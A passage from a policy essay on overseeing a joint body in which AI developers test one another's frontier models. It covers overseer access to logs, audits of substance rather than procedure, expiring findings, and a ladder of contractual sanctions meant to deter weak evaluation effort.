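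FINRA had no product to protect and A does, so a board should expect at least as much trouble from A. The joint body should copy A's logs to storage that the outside overseer can open without asking A. The overseer also needs some tests of its own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most third-party evaluators haven't had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to know whether safeguards work in practice. An inspector who can watch A's staff choose prompts for B's model would learn much more about how hard they are trying than one who only reads the logs.

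**The overseer checks procedure but not substance.** If A's test plan promises "reasonable elicitation effort", A could spend half a day on B's model, record it properly, and pass an audit of whether it followed the plan. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework, under which a yearly audit would check whether a laboratory complied with its own framework but not whether its published report was complete. Auditors need a fixed minimum to check against, such as the 20 engineer-days suggested earlier, and permission to say that the minimum was too low.

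The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by having the licensed assessor judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. But the standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do. Assessments also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that companies often update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them. A finding should therefore expire when the model changes substantially.

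**The overseer has no penalty milder than closing the body.** Suppose a government's only sanction is to stop recognising the joint body's tests. Doing so would leave five developers with no shared testing, so officials would tolerate a lot of bad work first, and A would know that.

Khan identifies a related weakness in OpenAI's proposal. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would then matter only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. Anthropic's rival proposal would let government block or reverse a release, which gives the evaluator far more influence, but a mistaken result would harm the developer more.

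A joint body can create smaller sanctions by contract, without waiting for legislation. The outside panel could have the right to:

1. publish a criticism of A's work;
2. order another evaluator to repeat a test at A's expense;
3. suspend A from one type of test or from one rival's models;
4. require the joint body to replace the head of testing;
5. start the handover to the standby operator.

The panel should be a party to the operating contract, so that it can ask a court to enforce these rights even if the board prefers to keep quiet. It should have its own legal budget, paid in advance. Neither A nor any other member should be able to dismiss panelists during their terms.

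The panel could also hold a deposit from A. If people with no AI company to protect decided whether A lost the money, A would have less reason to please rival directors. But to deter weak elicitation, the deposit would still have to match the $283 million fee at risk calculated earlier. If A refused to pay that much, the board should be even less willing to let A test any model whose result A has a large interest in.
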